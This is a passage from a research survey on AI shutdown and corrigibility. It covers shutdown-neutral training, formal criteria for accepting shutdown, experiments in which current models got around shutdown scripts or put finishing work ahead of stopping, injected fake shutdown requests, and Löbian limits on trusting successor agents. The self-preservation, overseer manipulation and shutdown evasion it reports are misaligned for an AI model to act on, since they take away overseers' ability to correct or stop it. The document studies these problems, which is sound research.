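Encouragingly, training on definite choices carried over to uncertain ones, as Thornley's theorem gave reason to hope. But a neutral agent would never give something up to shift the odds between trajectory lengths, and a model that samples its answers would still do so in more than a fifth of cases. Always taking the most likely answer would nearly eliminate this, but would also remove the random choice between lengths that POST requires. The "after" figures are averages over five fine-tuning seeds. Even five perfect results would leave an upper bound of 45 per cent on the share of seeds that fail, and all five copies of each model share one pretraining run.

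In a control test, delaying shutdown improved the score at every length. Qwen tended to delay it, as Neutrality+ permits, but Llama had become less likely to do so even when delay improved the score. An earlier test gave a smaller Llama model the chance to influence a human overseer in order to keep running. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

### What neutrality costs

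Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a longer run is often better because the agent can use the time to do more. Suppose a delay button raises the number of coins within reach from 1 to 100. An ordinary agent presses it and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. The gap grows with the number of coins. The DReST agents' high scores don't reveal this loss, because the measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose.

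Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in uncertain settings, since they behave roughly like people who plan sensibly despite being certain they can't affect their chance of dying. Nobody has tested this yet. How much usefulness is lost probably depends on who controls the running time. If the developer sets it, neutrality makes the agent only slightly less useful, but an agent that has to decide for itself whether a job needs another hour would often decide badly.

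Making an agent reliably neutral could be as hard as giving it the right goals, in which case neutrality would be a poor backup. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier, because a trainer can readily observe how long a trajectory lasted and reward the agent accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

### What changes when someone asks

Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. If we add a request to the model, the request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters may now prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes is also no longer indifferent between obeying and resisting, so it violates the condition on attempted manipulation.

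Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes doesn't may still be far from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys won't eat its owner. This reply is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that every agent in the class will accept shutdown, because the class includes agents that care nothing for human wishes.

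Carey and Everitt include the request in their definition of a safe agent. Their example is a chatbot that may influence whether a user asks it to stop, and then may or may not obey. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it has three features:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, shutting down has higher expected utility for the human than continuing.
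- Caution: shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero, so the agent can't make itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that every such policy gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. When shutdown is better, a vigilant human asks for it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So the policy does at least as well overall as always shutting down, which by caution is worth at least zero.

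The proof depends heavily on human vigilance. Suppose half of users gain 1 from talking to the chatbot and half lose 3, while shutdown is worth 0. If every unhappy user asks it to stop, the average value per user is 0.5. If more than a third of the unhappy users fail to ask, the average is negative, however obedient the chatbot is. A human can guarantee vigilance by always requesting shutdown, but then the agent is useless. To ask only when necessary, people need to know a good deal about what the agent will do.

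The guarantee therefore applies to an agent paired with a particular human, and an agent that qualifies with one human may not qualify with another. It also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the total effect is still good.

### Ranking obedience above the task

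*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers by giving an agent five utilities with carefully spaced weights.

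The simplest version is a game with one round. The agent can act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for a human to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. Its utilities, from the highest weight to the lowest, reward it for:

1. waiting for the human;
2. keeping the switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

If the task utility lies between −*B* and *B*, the weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease and satisfy

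α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅, and α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅,

where *c* is at most 1 and an impact penalty of size *c* always outweighs any gain on the task. With *B* = 10 and *c* = 1, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. Failing to wait costs the agent 86, because the first utility falls from +1 to −1. It could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from lower impact and 20 from the task, which add up to 85.

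Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits, keeps the switch working, doesn't lie, avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within these limits. In Thornley's terms, this agent is averse to interfering with its switch, not indifferent. The weights address the worry that the aversion might be too weak, but whether it is general enough depends on how well the utilities capture interference outside the game. For instance, the truthfulness utility penalises only false statements, but an agent can also mislead with true ones.

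These results about obedience don't require a vigilant human. Nayebi proves that an obedient agent can still do more harm than good, and he assumes both vigilance and caution to show that this particular agent is beneficial on average. He treats vigilance as an assumption about the overseer, whereas Carey and Everitt make the agent responsible for ensuring it.

A real agent would have to learn its utilities from data. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility for any possible history, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's planning falls short of the best policy. The chance that it fails to wait, lies or has an irreversible effect is then at most

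*C*(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where *C* is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider. For the weights above, *C* is about 2.3. If each learned utility can be wrong by 0.001, the errors can add up to 0.11 after weighting, and the bound is over 100 per cent even with perfect planning. Multiplying the first four weights by ten brings it down to about 7 per cent. Wide gaps are therefore worth having, but a more basic difficulty remains. The error must be small for every history, and a test set can't establish that.

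Nayebi extends the bound to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, which must also accept shutdown. The probability of violating any of the safety properties remains bounded even when utilities are learned and planning is imperfect. But if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever resist correction. Nayebi shows that auditing is feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps.

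### Does acceptance survive a change of environment?

An agent that accepts shutdown in testing might not do so after deployment. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this problem for MDPs with "safe" states, such as being switched off, that the agent can't leave. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, provided the policy doesn't "play dead".

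The result covers every near-optimal agent, whatever its architecture. Two MDPs count as similar here if their states offer nearly the same rewards and lead to nearly the same futures, even if the number of states differs. Halving ε leaves a margin for policies that perform slightly better in the new environment than in the old one.

Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles a safe state but allows escape. Suppose a new version of a robot adds a standby mode that earns the same reward as being off, but the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of waking from it at each step. Because the robot discounts later rewards, the two modes have almost the same value, and the new environment counts as very similar to the old one. A near-optimal robot can therefore choose standby. It may never switch off for good, so we can't guarantee permanent shutdown within any fixed number of steps.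 Making the chance of waking smaller doesn't help, because standby is still temporary.

The theorem applies only if the verifier knows the reward function that the agent nearly optimises, so it gives no guarantee if the agent has learned a different goal. Its definition of safety is also weaker than obedience, because an agent that resists a request but shuts down later still counts as safe. For language models, Gunter and colleagues drop the assumption of near-optimality and treat the model as a fixed policy whose output changes smoothly with its input. They then bound how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs move away from those tested.

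### What current models do

Thorstad calls a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test so far. It gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction also took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

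In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the models in the experiment might simply have been confused about what to do. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and also when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved only one kind of task and no serious harm.

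A newer test suggests that unclear instructions don't fully explain why models fail to comply with shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and let seven current models check whether each request carried a genuine signature. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Some models put finishing or submitting their work ahead of shutting down.

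Without the signature check, most models failed more often. Claude Fable 5's failure rate on the harder tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read, where the right response was to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. If an agent were guaranteed to stop for every request, anyone who could put text in front of it could shut it down.

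## Can an agent vouch for successors it cannot predict?

An agent that accepts shutdown could still build a successor that doesn't. Nayebi's bound for agents that create other agents requires the new agents to accept shutdown too, so the first agent needs some way of checking them. It can't work out in advance everything a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this limit the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Reasoning reliably about a successor despite this limit is called Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

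People already vouch for machines whose actions they can't predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue in the wiki entry *Vingean reflection*. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. That gave them good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning and would be effective.

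To approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict, an agent needs a criterion and a guarantee that every successor meeting that criterion will act acceptably.

### Agents that act only on proof

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve more. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that they called these agents "tiling" because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the basic model, an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system *T* that the action is safe.

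*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose any other action, together with a proof in *T* that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. As long as everything *T* proves is true, the agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback with any suggester, much as a shield keeps any agent behind it safe.

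Suppose this agent considers building a successor with the same design and a better suggester. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The successor will depart from its fallback only if it has a proof in *T* that the new action is at least as good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.

The agent can prove the first line by reading the successor's code. The designers believed the second line when they chose *T*, but the agent has to prove it inside *T*.

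### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for "*T* proves φ". The agent needs *T* to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ that an action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem (1955), *T* can prove □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

The theorem depends on three facts about ordinary proof systems that can express arithmetic. If *T* proves *A*, it also proves □*A*. *T* proves that □(*A* → *B*) and □*A* together imply □*B*. And *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*. The proof then goes as follows:

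1. Gödel's method of constructing self-referring statements gives a statement ψ for which *T* proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. *T* therefore proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), and by the first two facts it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By the third fact, *T* proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Now suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ.
5. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
6. By the first fact, *T* then proves □ψ, and with step 4 it proves φ.

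If *T* proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent agent can trust its successor's proof about an action only if it could already prove the same statement without that trust. The agent would have to evaluate each of the successor's actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle makes an agent too cautious. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't justify rewriting itself even when the rewrite is obviously safe and keeps the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves the rewrite is an improvement. The machine also has a second problem, which arises when it compares a rewrite with carrying on as it is. It can't rule out that its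 own proof system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system might happen to approve the best possible policy. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

### Too much trust

Adding the missing trust to *T* as an axiom makes *T* inconsistent. In an informal example of the problem, an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

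This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't trust its later self, so it presses the button at once and avoids the paradox. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore let an agent trust its successors enough to approve good ones, but not so much that it puts off its task forever.

### Trusting another proof system

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the assumption that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can then approve any successor that follows the same rule with *T*₆, however clever its suggester. That successor can approve one with *T*₅, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and can no longer use this argument to approve a successor. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ only delays this, and each new version can justify less than the one before, although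 the purpose of rewriting was to make the agent more capable.

In 2013, Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements, in which each *T*ₙ can prove that certain theorems of the next system, *T*ₙ₊₁, are true. These theorems have the form "for every time *t*, ψ holds up to *t*", where a computer can check ψ for each *t*. One example is "for every time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to *t*", provided that a computer could simulate the environment.

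These are safety properties. "Someone eventually presses the button" is a liveness property, so the agent cannot rely on a later version's proof of it. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected reward by discounting later rewards, which limits how much the distant future can matter. The guarantee covers an endless sequence of successors, but each must use the next system in the sequence. They consider this promising but not a full solution.

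According to *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, Marcello's waterfall, a workaround from the 2013 paper, is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox because the agent trusts its future self to reach the goal. Two other workarounds, parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, avoid the paradox.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. Their system assigns a probability P to every statement, including statements about P. If P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does:

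*a* < P(φ) < *b* implies P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

A system can avoid contradiction if it can determine its own probabilities only to limited precision. An example is a statement λ that amounts to "P(λ) is below 0.5". If P(λ) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and therefore of λ, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0. P(λ) must therefore be exactly 0.5. This is consistent because the limited precision leaves the system uncertain whether P(λ) is below 0.5.

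MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, which says that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define its own truth. Yudkowsky notes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows only that such probabilities exist, not how to compute them. The guarantee covers the system's knowledge of its own probabilities, not the safety of a successor's actions. The system also can't fully endorse itself. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the system can't assign any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and also obeys a version of the rule stated inside the system. Fallenstein later showed that the procrastination paradox affects this approach in almost the same form as it affects proof-based agents.

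### What logical inductors trust

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a logical inductor, a system that a computer can run, at least in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes for longer. Its probabilities work like market prices for shares that pay a dollar if a statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

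For an agent deciding whether to trust its future self, the most relevant result is the self-trust theorem. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above *p*, it would now give φ a probability of at least about *p*. That can't hold exactly. Suppose φ amounts to "my later probability for φ will be below *p*". Learning that the later probability will be above *p* shows that φ is false, so the right probability for φ is now close to 0. The theorem therefore lets the inductor see its later probability only with limited precision:

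E_*n*[1(φ) × *I*] ≳ *p* × E_*n*[*I*].

Here E_*n* is the inductor's expectation on day *n*, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. *I* is 0 if the later probability is at most *p*, and rises smoothly to 1 just above *p*. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as *n* grows". The statement φ, the threshold *p* and the width of the rise may vary with *n*.

The theorem covers later stages of the same inductor, whose conclusions the earlier stage can't yet calculate. This is a case of Vingean reflection, but only for beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a logical inductor isn't a decision-making algorithm. The inductor also uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes. A verifier deciding whether to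 approve one successor on a particular day therefore can't tell whether the error is small yet.

Inductors can also learn to trust another source of claims. If an efficient program endlessly lists provable statements, the inductor learns to assign high probability to each new one long before it could check the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor based on ordinary arithmetic learns to assign high probability to the claim that ZFC, a stronger system, has no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length. It never becomes certain that either system is consistent for proofs of every length.

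### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and Garrabrant noted in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that results on Vingean reflection applied only to limited decision procedures, such as settling for any sufficiently good outcome. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that an agent's properties tile if it does not want to change them in its later selves. They sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

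Many decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, most decision theories recommend keeping the $10, so before the toss, an agent that follows one of them would want to rewrite its later self. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict by choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything.

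One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Its tiling theorem assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its future actions doesn't have to trust anyone.

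UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is closer to Vingean reflection but can leave the agent's choices poorly coordinated. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too. The main theorem shows that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that such coordination problems don't arise, that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that some further conditions hold. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not which action it will choose.

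One of the further assumptions is very strong. The agent must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as if it had already worked out the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent's own responses, not the design of a separate, more capable machine. Tiling preserves bad goals as well as good ones, so someone still has to establish that the first agent is safe. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could support a more realistic theorem.

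### Successors that pass a test

AI companies don't prove theorems before they replace one model with the next, and future AI systems may not either. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but regards proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares add that an agent would probably want proofs when it needs very high confidence in a successor's code. They also point out that the button argument doesn't require proofs, only enough trust in a successor's reasoning.

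The obstacle also appears in logics that describe what an agent knows or believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind satisfy the three conditions behind Löb's theorem and become inconsistent once they allow self-referring statements. It offers two replacements that avoid this.

This reply works for the general difficulty but not for Löb's theorem itself, which probabilistic agents can escape. Any criterion for approving successors has to support trust in judgements that nobody has checked yet, without approving an endless chain in which each agent relies on the next. For neural networks, though, the argument for approving a successor has a problem at its first step. The code of a proof-checking agent shows what rule it follows, but nobody can read a comparable rule from a large network's weights. *Self-Reference in Large Language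 Models* (2026), which studies models that improve themselves, accepts the Löbian obstacle as a limit and gives up exact self-verification.

Self-improving systems can instead use an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a second model, to decide whether to accept each update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, they construct a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The result is close to the undecidability of checking unbounded systems, and it still holds if the gate makes bounded random errors or its code is hidden. A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it must reject infinitely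 many good ones.

A gate that approves successors becomes reliable if it considers a limited number of candidates and measures their performance within a time limit. But the guarantee then covers only the measured score, and a chain of approved successors can still get steadily worse. Suppose an agent solves all six tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was still too slow, so the score rises while the agent can solve fewer tasks.

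| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved if given longer | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| First successor | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Second successor | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third successor | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time, even though the number of tasks the agent can solve falls from six to three. This can happen without any version deceiving the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss here. It is an open question how quickly performance can decline when the system that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of these checks.
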